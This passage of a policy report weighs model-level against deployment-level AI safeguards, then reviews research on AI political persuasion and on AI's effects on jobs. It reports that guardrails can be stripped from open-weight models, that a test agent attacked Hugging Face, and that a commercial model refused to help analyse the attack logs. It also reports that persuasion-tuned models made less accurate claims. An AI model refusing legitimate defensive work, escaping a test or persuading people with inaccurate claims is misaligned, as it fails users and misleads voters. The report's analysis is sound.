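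A shared model can also weaken defences that look independent. If two separate checks each miss one attack in 100, and their failures are unrelated, one attack in 10,000 will get past both. If both checks run on the same model and have the same blind spot, the figure could be as high as one in 100. The position paper *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) recommends combining controls on the training data, the model and the finished system, because each fails in characteristic ways when used alone. Safety therefore has to be addressed both in the model and in each product that uses it.

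An essay on risk governance from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University argues against concentrating on models. It distinguishes a hazard, meaning the possibility of future harm, from the harm itself, and argues that reducing hazards one component at a time does not necessarily reduce harm. Its main example is Hurricane Katrina, which killed nearly 1,400 people. After the levees broke, a new flood control system cost $14.5 billion, but depleted public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths, so inspecting only the levees would have missed much of what made the flood so deadly.

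The essay recommends starting with a harm and working backwards to every point where someone could intervene. For sexual images made without consent, people who assemble training data can remove such images, developers can filter what their models produce, payment companies can stop serving sites that sell the images, and search engines can remove them from results. The model's output is the harm in this case, so the developer is well placed to block it, according to the essay. But the essay also recommends that victims' organisations help decide what counts as abuse, because developers lack their expertise and independence.

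Whether a safeguard in one component reduces harm depends largely on whether attackers can use something else instead. Making one model refuse to write a phishing email achieves little if four others can write it, but a safeguard on the only model that can find a way into a power company's network could prevent the attack. The claim that such a safeguard "need not reduce harm" is therefore right, but it is no reason to skip the safeguard when a component is hard to replace.

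### Weights that nobody can take back

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer defences outside the model, which can include action by the developer after release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can look back over hundreds of requests from one account, which is much easier than judging each request as it arrives. It can then suspend the account or report the user. It can do none of this when people run published weights themselves.

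Safety training does not reliably prevent misuse. In a pilot test published in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, researchers asked AI models for help with preparing terrorist acts. Almost a third of the responses gave meaningful help despite the models' guardrails. According to the article, people can probably remove the guardrails from any open-weight model, which could make a release "catastrophically irreversible". This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's low opinion of safeguards in the model, but it weakens their case for acting mainly at the point of use. If people can remove the safeguards and nobody can withdraw the model, the decision to release it is the developer's last real chance to prevent misuse.

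Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is one safeguard that may still work after developers publish a model. The Knight essay cites research from Britain's AI Security Institute suggesting that this may be highly effective against certain harms from open-weight models. The best time to prevent those harms would then be the first stage of development.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue that keeping powerful models out of circulation gains little time. They estimate that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, and warn that a government determined to stop such models from circulating would need ever more intrusive controls over what people may publish. They would rather spend money on resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Their proposals include AI-assisted security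 testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

They concede that restricting access may help in the short run, and that testing before deployment could give defenders time to prepare. How much a few months would help depends on the danger. A software company can fix many flaws in that time if it gets the model before attackers do, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos Preview. A small hospital with nobody to install the fixes would gain much less, and few countries could improve their defences against a new pathogen so quickly.

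### Agents that can see the context

The claim that a model lacks the relevant context was most convincing when people mainly asked models for text. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor break a phishing attack into scanning social media, choosing targets, writing personalized messages, and using stolen passwords to exploit accounts. They argue that none of these tasks is inherently malicious, and that only the attacker's own program contains the overall plan. The last task is a doubtful example, because few people have a legitimate reason to ask for help using stolen passwords.

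An agent might now carry out a whole phishing attack, copying a bank's login page, setting the copy up at a similar address and emailing customers to ask them to log in. The plan would be in its instructions or in the record of its own actions, so it would have most of the context that the email-writing model lacked. Its developer can train it to stop in such cases without making it refuse to write ordinary emails.

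Attackers can still hide their purpose by dividing the work among several agents, or by telling one agent that a bank has hired them to test its security. Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose giving models much more information about users, because a system with access to everyone's private data would be a new target for thieves. Such access would also violate the security principle of least privilege, which limits each part of a system to the access it needs.

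*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes checking users with context from outside the conversation, such as proof that they work at a particular institution, which is harder to fake than a story typed into a chat window. In its example, a request about viruses activates a part of the model that specialises in virology, and a separate mechanism detects this and blocks the answer unless the user has permission. The developer has to design the model for this, but whether a request is answered depends on who is using it, so the safeguard belongs partly to development and partly to deployment.

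Both sides can cite an incident from 2026. According to Andrew Ng's *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026), OpenAI researchers testing an agent accidentally allowed it to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. When Hugging Face asked a commercial model to help analyse the logs of the attack, the model refused on safety grounds, so the company had to use an open-weight model. The commercial model apparently failed to distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker, which is the kind of mistake that Narayanan and Kapoor predicted.

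The attack fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument badly. The agent carried out tens of thousands of actions during a test, before anyone had put it to work for customers, and no criminal had broken a harmful plan into innocent-looking requests. The two expect organisations to weed out unreliable systems by trying them on less important tasks first, but that doesn't help if the damage happens during the trial. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, argues more generally that models can be dangerous before their public release.

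The claim about missing context mostly holds for a single request. It is much weaker for agents that plan and act on their own, because what the agent itself has done often matters more than what a user is hiding from it.

### Slow adoption as a reason to look at use

*AI as Normal Technology* extends the argument from misuse to AI's effects on society. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish invention, the development of new methods, from innovation, which turns those methods into products. People and firms then have to adopt the products, and institutions have to change before the effects spread widely. In one example from Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, language models are the invention, an AI code editor is the product, and the first adopters are individuals who use it to make simple apps.

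These stages can move at very different speeds. Electricity did little to raise factory productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. The gains came when owners redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how people worked. Similarly, 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Use has grown since then, but the figures still illustrate the difference between trying a product and relying on it. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that both the benefits and the risks of AI come mainly from deployment.

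This argument is persuasive for jobs and schools. A better model changes nothing in a law firm that hasn't bought it, and two firms with the same model may make very different decisions about staff. But slow adoption by institutions doesn't slow everyone down. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in a 2026 essay that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for an organisation to change, so their case on misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability. AI companies can also adopt their own models quickly, as Anthropic did when it gave its staff access to Mythos Preview weeks before announcing it.

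One of their examples also shows how easy it is to miss that a failure seen in use can begin in development. Epic, a maker of hospital software, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis, so the tool had in effect been learning from the doctors' own judgment. Patients were at risk only once hospitals used the tool, but the mistake was in its developers' choice of data.

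### Hammers, protocols and rules about use

Matt Perault (2025) argues in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* that governments should regulate harmful uses of AI rather than how developers build models. Perault is head of AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. He points out that if someone attacks a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and doesn't dictate how to make hammers. He says governments likewise left developers free to build with TCP/IP, the rules computers use to exchange data over the internet, and held people responsible for what they did with it. Fraud and discrimination are already illegal with or without AI, so Perault would spend more on enforcing those laws. He also warns that rules on building models would burden start-ups more than large companies, which can afford dozens of lawyers.

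The firm has money at stake in this debate. Its two founders gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that supports the AI industry, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026). That is a reason to check Perault's argument carefully but not to reject it, since the point about start-ups could be true even though it suits a firm that invests in them.

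The analogies are weaker, because an agent can choose its next action and decide what a message should contain, which a hammer and TCP/IP can't do. The law also regulates some products before anyone misuses them. In aerospace and healthcare, McDermid and colleagues explain, developers often have to prepare a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They start it early, and a regulator can examine it before anyone deploys the system. Perault could answer that a general-purpose model has no particular use for a safety case to cover. That is a fair objection to copying aircraft rules directly, but it doesn't strengthen the hammer analogy.

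Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist who also chairs several technology companies, compares AI agents with people in *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* (2026). He argues that no test can predict what an agent will do with a tool that doesn't exist yet, and he wants independent reviewers to keep checking how systems behave in real use. His argument is stronger than the one about hammers because it accepts that agents act. It also keeps testing before deployment as a baseline, much as a doctor must qualify before treating patients and remains accountable afterwards.

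Punishment after the event works best against someone whom the police can find and who has something to lose. It may deter a fraudster, but it can't undo a release of model weights or a large loss of life. Relying on punishment is therefore least convincing for the rare disasters that incident counts also fail to capture.

Rules about use can also affect development. The International Center for Law & Economics, in *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble*, points out that a fraud law could make developers liable for what other people do with their models. Such a law would appear to regulate conduct, but developers would have to change how they build their systems. Andreessen Horowitz no longer asks only for rules about use. In *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, the firm begins with punishing harmful uses, but it also calls for a national transparency standard for AI models and for protection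 against catastrophic cyber and national security risks.

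## Misinformation and political persuasion

AI could harm people's understanding of politics in at least four ways. It makes false material cheaper to produce, and it can argue with voters one at a time. AI assistants also make mistakes when people ask them about the news. Once people know how easy it is to fake a video, they may stop believing real ones.

Any harm from AI misinformation or political persuasion would occur while a model is in use. But most of the research tests what AI can do, which is weaker evidence of harm than it may seem.

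| Mechanism | Evidence of capability | Evidence of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper false content | A model produces a convincing fake video of a candidate | Voters saw the video, believed it and would otherwise have thought or acted differently |
| Persuasion in conversation | Opinions shift in an experiment | False or one-sided claims shift opinions or votes outside the experiment |
| Errors about the news | Journalists find mistakes in an assistant's answers | Users end up worse informed than if they had looked elsewhere |
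| Loss of trust | People say they worry about fakes | People reject genuine footage that they would once have believed |

Campaigners and doctors persuade people every day, and changing someone's mind isn't a harm in itself. Persuasion is harmful if it works by misleading people, and arguably also if it gives one company or party far more influence than its rivals.

### Fake content in two American elections

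Many people expected the 2024 US presidential election to be the "first AI election", according to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026). Experts warned of a flood of deepfakes and fabricated evidence of fraud. Kapoor and Narayanan later examined 78 pieces of AI-made political content from that year's elections around the world and found no intent to deceive in half of them. They judged that the deceptive half would have been cheap to make without AI, so AI added little risk.

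Covert influence operations seem to have reached few people in 2024. In May, OpenAI described five that had used its models and rated none above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such material spreads. OpenAI has an interest in finding that abuse of its products had little effect, and it can see what its users write much more easily than how readers respond to it.

In a case from October 2026, OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and had tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, quotes the Clemson University researcher Darren Linvill, who said the copy seemed so authentic that legitimate outlets were publishing it. Publication in these outlets helps a propagandist because they already have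 readers. But a story in a small outlet may have only a few dozen readers, so we can't infer from the number of stories how many people were misled.

By 2026, American campaigns were using AI openly. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, first counted AI-made ads that spring. Its *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) put spending on them at at least $19.7 million by late May, about 1% of all ad spending in races for Congress and state governor. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reported at least 164 such ads by early September, costing just under $80 million. Of those ads, 69% had no disclaimer about AI. By October, the count had reached 220 ads and spending had passed $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the whole 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections*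 (2026).

These are all undercounts, because the group relies on disclaimers, news reports and its own staff noticing something odd. Some of the growth may also come from the group looking harder.

Many of the election ads made with AI were jokes that nobody was meant to believe. *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising* (Amos, 2026) mentions a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles who appeared as Batman. Other ads were easier to mistake for the truth. In Texas, a group called Citizens for Sanity posted six ads mocking James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate. PolitiFact reports that in one, a lifelike Talarico says "Jesus Christ was a radical feminist".

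Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the midterms, won, and Republicans, whose side had paid for about 80% of the AI-made ads, lost heavily across the country. Javaid (2026) states a conclusion in the article's title, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. The results can't quite establish that the ads didn't sway voters, since Talarico might have won by more without the deepfakes, but they make it unlikely that AI-made ads gave the side that bought most of them a decisive advantage.

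### Why more fakes need not mean more believers

Sceptics explain these results by arguing that a shortage of false content never limited misinformation. Suppose a fake video costs $1,000 to make and $50,000 to show to a million people. If AI cuts the cost of making it to $10, the total cost falls by only 2%. Demand for false content is limited too. People who want to believe that an election was stolen already have more stories saying so than they can read, and everyone else has little reason to look for another.

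*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI is very persuasive, but also notes that pieces of digital content differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. A message that is twice as persuasive as its rival still changes fewer minds if the rival reaches 100 times as many people. The paper adds that limited attention and existing attitudes have always made it hard to change opinions on a large scale, and that AI doesn't obviously remove either obstacle.

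The argument doesn't hold when making content better or cheaper also improves its distribution. The Iranian operatives didn't have to pay for an audience if an editor mistook their work for journalism. Xinhua quotes Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee turned whistleblower, describing another exception. She says propagandists can make endless small changes to a post until some versions get past a platform's moderators. Cheap production does increase reach in this case, but only as much as the platform's other systems then distribute the post.

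### Arguing with voters one at a time

A more fundamental reply is that conversation doesn't have the same bottleneck. Hundreds of millions of people open a chatbot every week, and they have already given it their attention. Political campaigns also send billions of text messages in each election cycle. Until recently they needed people to answer the replies, but an AI can hold any number of these conversations at once.

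To find out how persuasive such conversations are, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. They then exchanged between two and ten rounds of messages with a model that had instructions to persuade them, and rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings at the end:

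effect = average rating after persuasion − average rating in the control group

The persuasive effect averaged 9.4 points across all the versions tested, after conversations of about nine minutes. An effect of that size might move average agreement from 45 to 54, but it doesn't mean that 9% of people would change their vote.

In a control condition, participants only read a 200-word persuasive message written by GPT-4o. Talking to the same model was 2.9 points, or 41%, more persuasive, which implies that the message alone moved opinions by about seven points. A short text therefore achieved most of the effect of a conversation. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

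In these experiments, giving models personal information about participants made them only 0.4 points more persuasive on average, although many people had feared that AI would persuade by tailoring its arguments to each person's profile. Telling models to supply facts and evidence worked much better. It was 27% more persuasive than telling them to be as persuasive as possible, and also more persuasive than techniques from psychology such as storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values.

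In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested the same thing on candidates in real elections. Before the 2024 election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, according to Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. The team ran similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on both teams' work, reports more than 5,800 participants in the three national experiments and 500 in the Massachusetts one.

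On a 100-point scale, the model arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her, while the model arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by around ten points. These effects are larger than those usually found for video ads, and Lin and colleagues could still detect about a third of the effect more than a month later. But the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the results may not carry over to real politics. Knowing this could have made participants warier or led them to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

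In experiments published in 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues compared the persuasiveness of AI models with that of several groups of humans. One group was 56 elite debaters who had picked the issues, had spent about eight hours on paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The models were still 4.6 points more persuasive than the debaters. Of the people who had opposed a position beforehand, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group. Participants weren't told whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

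Speed seems to account for the difference. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters needed a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and pace, it did exactly as well as debaters who had trained against it. This fits the idea that people respond to the number of claims, and suggests that the AI's advantage might shrink when people won't read long messages, as with campaign texts.

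The AI's advantage over humans also faded, from 5.6 points to 1.5. The team contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

### How training affects accuracy

If persuasion depends on the number of claims a model makes, it matters whether those claims are true. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used software to check 466,769 claims and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The software rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

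One of those changes used a reward model, a second model that scores the chatbot's replies. The team trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. The team also tried supervised fine-tuning on persuasive conversations. Separately, the team compared two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, which differed only in OpenAI's post-training.

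| Change in post-training | Persuasive effect | Share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks replies (Llama models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations (Llama models) | +0.3 points, within chance | +4.9 points |
| OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |

The largest drop in accuracy came from OpenAI's ordinary work on a commercial product. Outsiders can't tell what the company changed or whether it meant to make the model more persuasive. As with the sycophantic update a few weeks later, a side effect of post-training reached everyone who used ChatGPT.

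False claims don't seem to make a model more persuasive. When researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but persuaded people no better. Models probably become less accurate because they pack as many claims as possible into a conversation.

When a voter believes a false claim made by an AI model, the harm happens during use, but the cause lies partly in the model's development and partly with whoever wrote its instructions. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when prompted to argue with facts, and 78% of the time with other prompts. A developer could test for this before release by measuring how accurate a model is when asked to persuade.

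That would not stop a campaign that builds its own persuasive model from published weights. With the reward model, the persuasive effect of a Llama model small enough to run on a laptop rose from about six points to about nine, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The campaign would then be a developer itself, and a rule that covers only the largest AI companies would not apply to it.

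Voters are unlikely to catch the errors on their own. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no connection with whether people felt lied to (the correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend more on the people who build and deploy the models than on audiences.

### Wrong answers about the news

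Assistants can also misinform people without anyone intending it. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, assess how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, a figure also reported in beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content*.

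Many of the answers in that 45% had sourcing problems. The journalists found serious ones, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31% of answers, and major inaccuracies in 20%, according to a summary by Library Learning Space. An answer can be correct and still credit the wrong broadcaster, so the 20% is a better guide to how often users were misinformed. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing.

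The broadcasters have a stake in the findings. They compete with AI assistants for readers, and the report also calls for publishers to have more control over how assistants use their work. This doesn't mean the errors were made up, but it may have affected what the broadcasters counted as significant.

The assistants had improved somewhat since a smaller BBC study from February 2025. The EBU wanted to keep repeating the test, which would be useful because companies have since replaced the models behind all four assistants. The closest thing to an update is a narrower audit by Kevin Greene of Princeton University, on the practical details of voting in the 2026 midterms. Greene found that answers about when, where and how to vote, and who may vote, were generally accurate about 92% to 95% of the time (Bode and Groome, 2026, *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*). Accuracy was lower in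 Spanish than in English or Chinese.

At that rate, between 500 and 800 of every 10,000 people who ask would get a wrong answer. To measure the harm, researchers would need to know how many of them then miss the vote, which an audit of answers can't show. Some would check with a relative or an official website first.

People also misread articles and click on bad search results, so AI should be compared with other sources. In a 2026 paper cited by Hackenburg and colleagues, Luettgau and colleagues found that conversational AI increases people's political knowledge as effectively as their own internet searches do. If that holds generally, an assistant that makes mistakes may leave its users no worse informed than they would otherwise have been.

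So far, few people depend on chatbots for news or election information. About one in ten American adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes and 75% never did, according to Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*. Just before the 2026 midterms, 8% said they were using chatbots for information about the election, according to Van Green's (2026) *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*.

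Search engines, however, now show AI summaries to people who did not ask for them. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation, reported by Xinhua, around 40% of respondents had received election details from such summaries. The audience for an assistant's mistakes is therefore probably much larger than 8%.

### Doubting what is real

*AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) describes experts' worry that voters will start to doubt genuine material as well as believe fake material. A politician caught on tape could then call the recording a deepfake and expect to be believed.

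People should be more suspicious when there are more fakes around, but doubt does harm if it leads them to reject more true things than false ones they avoid. A voter who sees 100 clips, ten of them fake, and believes them all is wrong ten times. If she becomes suspicious and rejects eight of the fakes but also 20 of the 90 genuine clips, she believes only two fakes but is wrong 22 times in total.

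Most of the evidence on whether AI fakes lead people to reject real recordings concerns what people expect or fear. In a March 2026 Marist University poll, 85% of Americans thought that AI-made political content would spread misinformation about the midterms, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026). Election officials told researchers they worried that AI would undermine public trust in the voting process. Neither finding shows that anybody has rejected a real recording. Researchers could test this better by showing people the same mix of genuine and fake clips every year and counting how often they believe the fakes and how often they reject the genuine clips.

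Voters who ask a chatbot whether an image or recording is real may not get much help. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. Ahmed reports that the chatbots consistently pushed back against conspiracy theories about elections, but most couldn't identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves. Someone who asks whether a real photograph is fake could easily come away more confused.

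### From experiments to elections

The size of an effect in an experiment has to be multiplied by the share of people who would have such a conversation:

average shift in the population = share of people reached × effect on each person

If each of the 8% of Americans who used chatbots for election information had a conversation as persuasive as those in the 2026 experiments, Americans' average opinion would shift by about one point immediately (0.08 × 12.9) and by 0.15 points ten months later (0.08 × 1.9). A one-point shift in the last week of a campaign could decide a close race. But this estimate is generous, because nobody had instructed the chatbots these people used to take a side. People also mostly ask chatbots factual questions, such as when the election is, and much less often ask whom to vote for, according to research that Bode and Groome describe.

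A campaign would struggle to reach 8% of the population with its own bot. The conversations that worked best in the experiments lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers paid people to take part. Rival campaigns can also use the same models, which would cancel out some of the effects.

The company behind a popular assistant already has a large audience. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI developers could tilt political contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A small bias introduced in post-training would reach every user, and no one else in the conversation would argue against it. Of the persuasion risks, this one depends most on development and is least limited by the difficulty of reaching people.

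Campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI to hold text conversations with voters. No study has measured whether this changes votes. The closest evidence is a donation experiment in the 2026 study, in which people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave about 15 pence more than those who had talked to professional fundraisers. When the researchers offered a new bonus four and a half months later, they could no longer detect an effect from either kind of conversation.

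The lack of a visible effect in the midterms is only weak evidence that there wasn't one. Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* points out that Donald Trump's 2016 campaign publicly disdained data, and that its heavy reliance on digital advertising became clear only afterwards. Similarly, the most important uses of AI in 2026 may not become known until 2027 or later. A shift of a fraction of a point would not be detectable from an election result. To find it, researchers would need to know which voters had talked to which bot, and ideally to have assigned them at random. They could do this only with the cooperation of the campaigns and AI companies involved.

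## Job losses and hiring

Economists know far more about who has a job than political scientists do about who has talked to which chatbot, because employers keep payroll records and governments regularly survey households about work. But nobody can observe how many people employers would have hired without AI, so economists estimate it by comparing workers whose jobs AI can do with workers whose jobs it can't.

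These comparisons show no general loss of jobs so far. The most worrying result is that employment among young Americans in occupations where AI can do much of the work has fallen well behind that of other young workers. Economists disagree about how much of this gap AI has caused.

### How AI could reduce employment, and what could offset it

AI can take over tasks that people do. If an insurer's chatbot handles half of its customers' questions, the insurer needs fewer people on the phones. It may cut staff without dismissing anyone, by not replacing people who leave. The people who lose out are then applicants who would otherwise have been hired.

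AI may replace beginners more easily than their experienced colleagues. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) distinguishes codified knowledge, which is found in textbooks and written procedures, from tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice. Language models learn from text, so they should be better at supplying codified knowledge than tacit knowledge, and codified knowledge is most of what a new graduate has to offer.

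AI can also make beginners more useful. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, describes a call centre where an AI assistant helped less-skilled staff resolve 30% more issues per hour but did not help the most skilled. An employer in that position might prefer to hire beginners.

Employers may also cut jobs because they expect AI to do the work later, even if it can't do it yet.

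One offset is higher output. The number of workers a firm needs is

workers = total output ÷ output per worker

Suppose a firm's 100 lawyers draft 1,000 contracts a month, and AI raises each lawyer's output from 10 contracts to 12.5. If clients still want 1,000 contracts, the firm needs only 80 lawyers. If lower fees raise demand to 1,250 contracts, it needs all 100, and at 1,500 it needs another 20.

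New tasks also help offset job losses. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations in late 2024. In workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking the output or writing rules for using the tools, compared with 8% where employers did nothing. Most users (85%) said they spent the time saved on other parts of their job. Building models also creates work, though some of it is poorly paid data work.

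### Comparing exposed and less exposed workers

AI exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI can do, or how much of it people already do with AI. A widely used measure by Eloundou and colleagues gives each task in an occupation a score of 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if that would require extra software built on the model, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's exposure is the average over its tasks, so a job with four equally important tasks that score 1, 1, 0.5 and 0 has an exposure of 0.625. The score measures whether AI could speed up tasks, so this doesn't mean that AI could replace 62.5% of the people who do the job.

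In *Labor Market Impacts of AI* (March 2026), Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic tried to measure how much people actually use AI at work. They count a task only if people use Claude for it often enough, and they give it half weight if Claude helps a person instead of doing the whole task. In computing and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but Claude covered only 33%. They also never observed people using Claude to authorise prescription refills, although a model could speed up that task. Coverage was 75% for computer programmers and zero for cooks, lifeguards and bartenders. These figures leave out every other company's models, and they will go out of date quickly as use grows.

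Economists then compare how the two groups have changed since ChatGPT came out in November 2022:

estimated effect = change in the exposed group − change in the less exposed group

Economists use a method called difference-in-differences to compare employment growth in occupations exposed to AI with growth in other occupations. If employment grew by 4% in the exposed occupations and by 7% in the others, the estimated effect of AI would be −3 percentage points. The method removes the effect of anything that affects both groups equally, such as a mild recession. It doesn't remove the effect of something that hits exposed workers harder for a reason unrelated to AI. There are many possible causes of this kind, because programmers differ from bartenders in much more than their exposure to AI. In Massenkoff and McCrory's data, the most exposed workers earned 47% more than the unexposed and were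 almost four times as likely to have a graduate degree. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* adds that occupations also differ in how much employers over-hired during the pandemic, how easily people can work from home, and how much they depend on immigrant workers.

### Young workers in American payroll data

Brynjolfsson and colleagues use records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. Their sample contains between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees per month, at firms they could follow from January 2021 to June 2026.

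The study found no widespread displacement. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

It is easy to misread the 19% as the share of young workers who lost their jobs. Suppose employment in both groups starts at an index of 100, then falls to 85 in the exposed group and rises to 105 in the other. The gap is

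1 − 85/105 ≈ 19%

although employment in the exposed group fell by only 15%. The real indices were about 89 and 110, which give the same gap with a fall of 11%. A gap of 19% would also appear if exposed employment had stayed at 100 while the rest grew to about 123.

The gap was 15% in July 2025 and has widened since. It comes mainly from a fall in hiring, as young workers in exposed occupations did not leave or lose their jobs at a higher rate than before. Pay hardly diverged, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues had data only on base salaries, not bonuses or shares.

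The best evidence that AI is involved comes from how people use it. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where people mainly have Claude do tasks for them, and didn't fall in the same way where people mainly use Claude to help with their own work. In some of those occupations, employment of older workers grew. High interest rates, for example, would be unlikely to hurt young people only in occupations where Claude mainly does tasks for people.

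A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued (reported in Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average. But the estimate depends on extending a 14-year trend through a pandemic, and the researchers name interest rates and the end of pandemic hiring as possible causes besides AI.

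### Other explanations for the gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the whole gap. They tested several rival explanations by comparing the most and least exposed fifths of occupations while adjusting for other differences between them. For workers aged 22 to 25, the results were:

| Adjustment | Employment growth in the most exposed fifth, compared with the least exposed |
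|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points, within chance |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap in this test, although they began to rise eight months before ChatGPT appeared. The measure of sensitivity to rates comes from before 2020, so it might not capture how the 2022 increases affected office work.

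Adjusting for education lowers the estimate much more. The smaller estimate is closer to AI's effect if something else has hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But if AI hurts graduates because it replaces what they learned at college, the adjustment removes part of the effect that the researchers want to measure. These explanations are hard to separate because graduates hold at most 35% of the jobs in any of the occupations least exposed to AI.

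Exposed occupations also boomed early in the pandemic. By mid-2020, the relative position of young workers in them had risen by about 13 points, and it has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the rise, but the other 17 took these workers below where they had been in 2018 and 2019. If the fall were only a return to normal, it should have stopped by late 2022.

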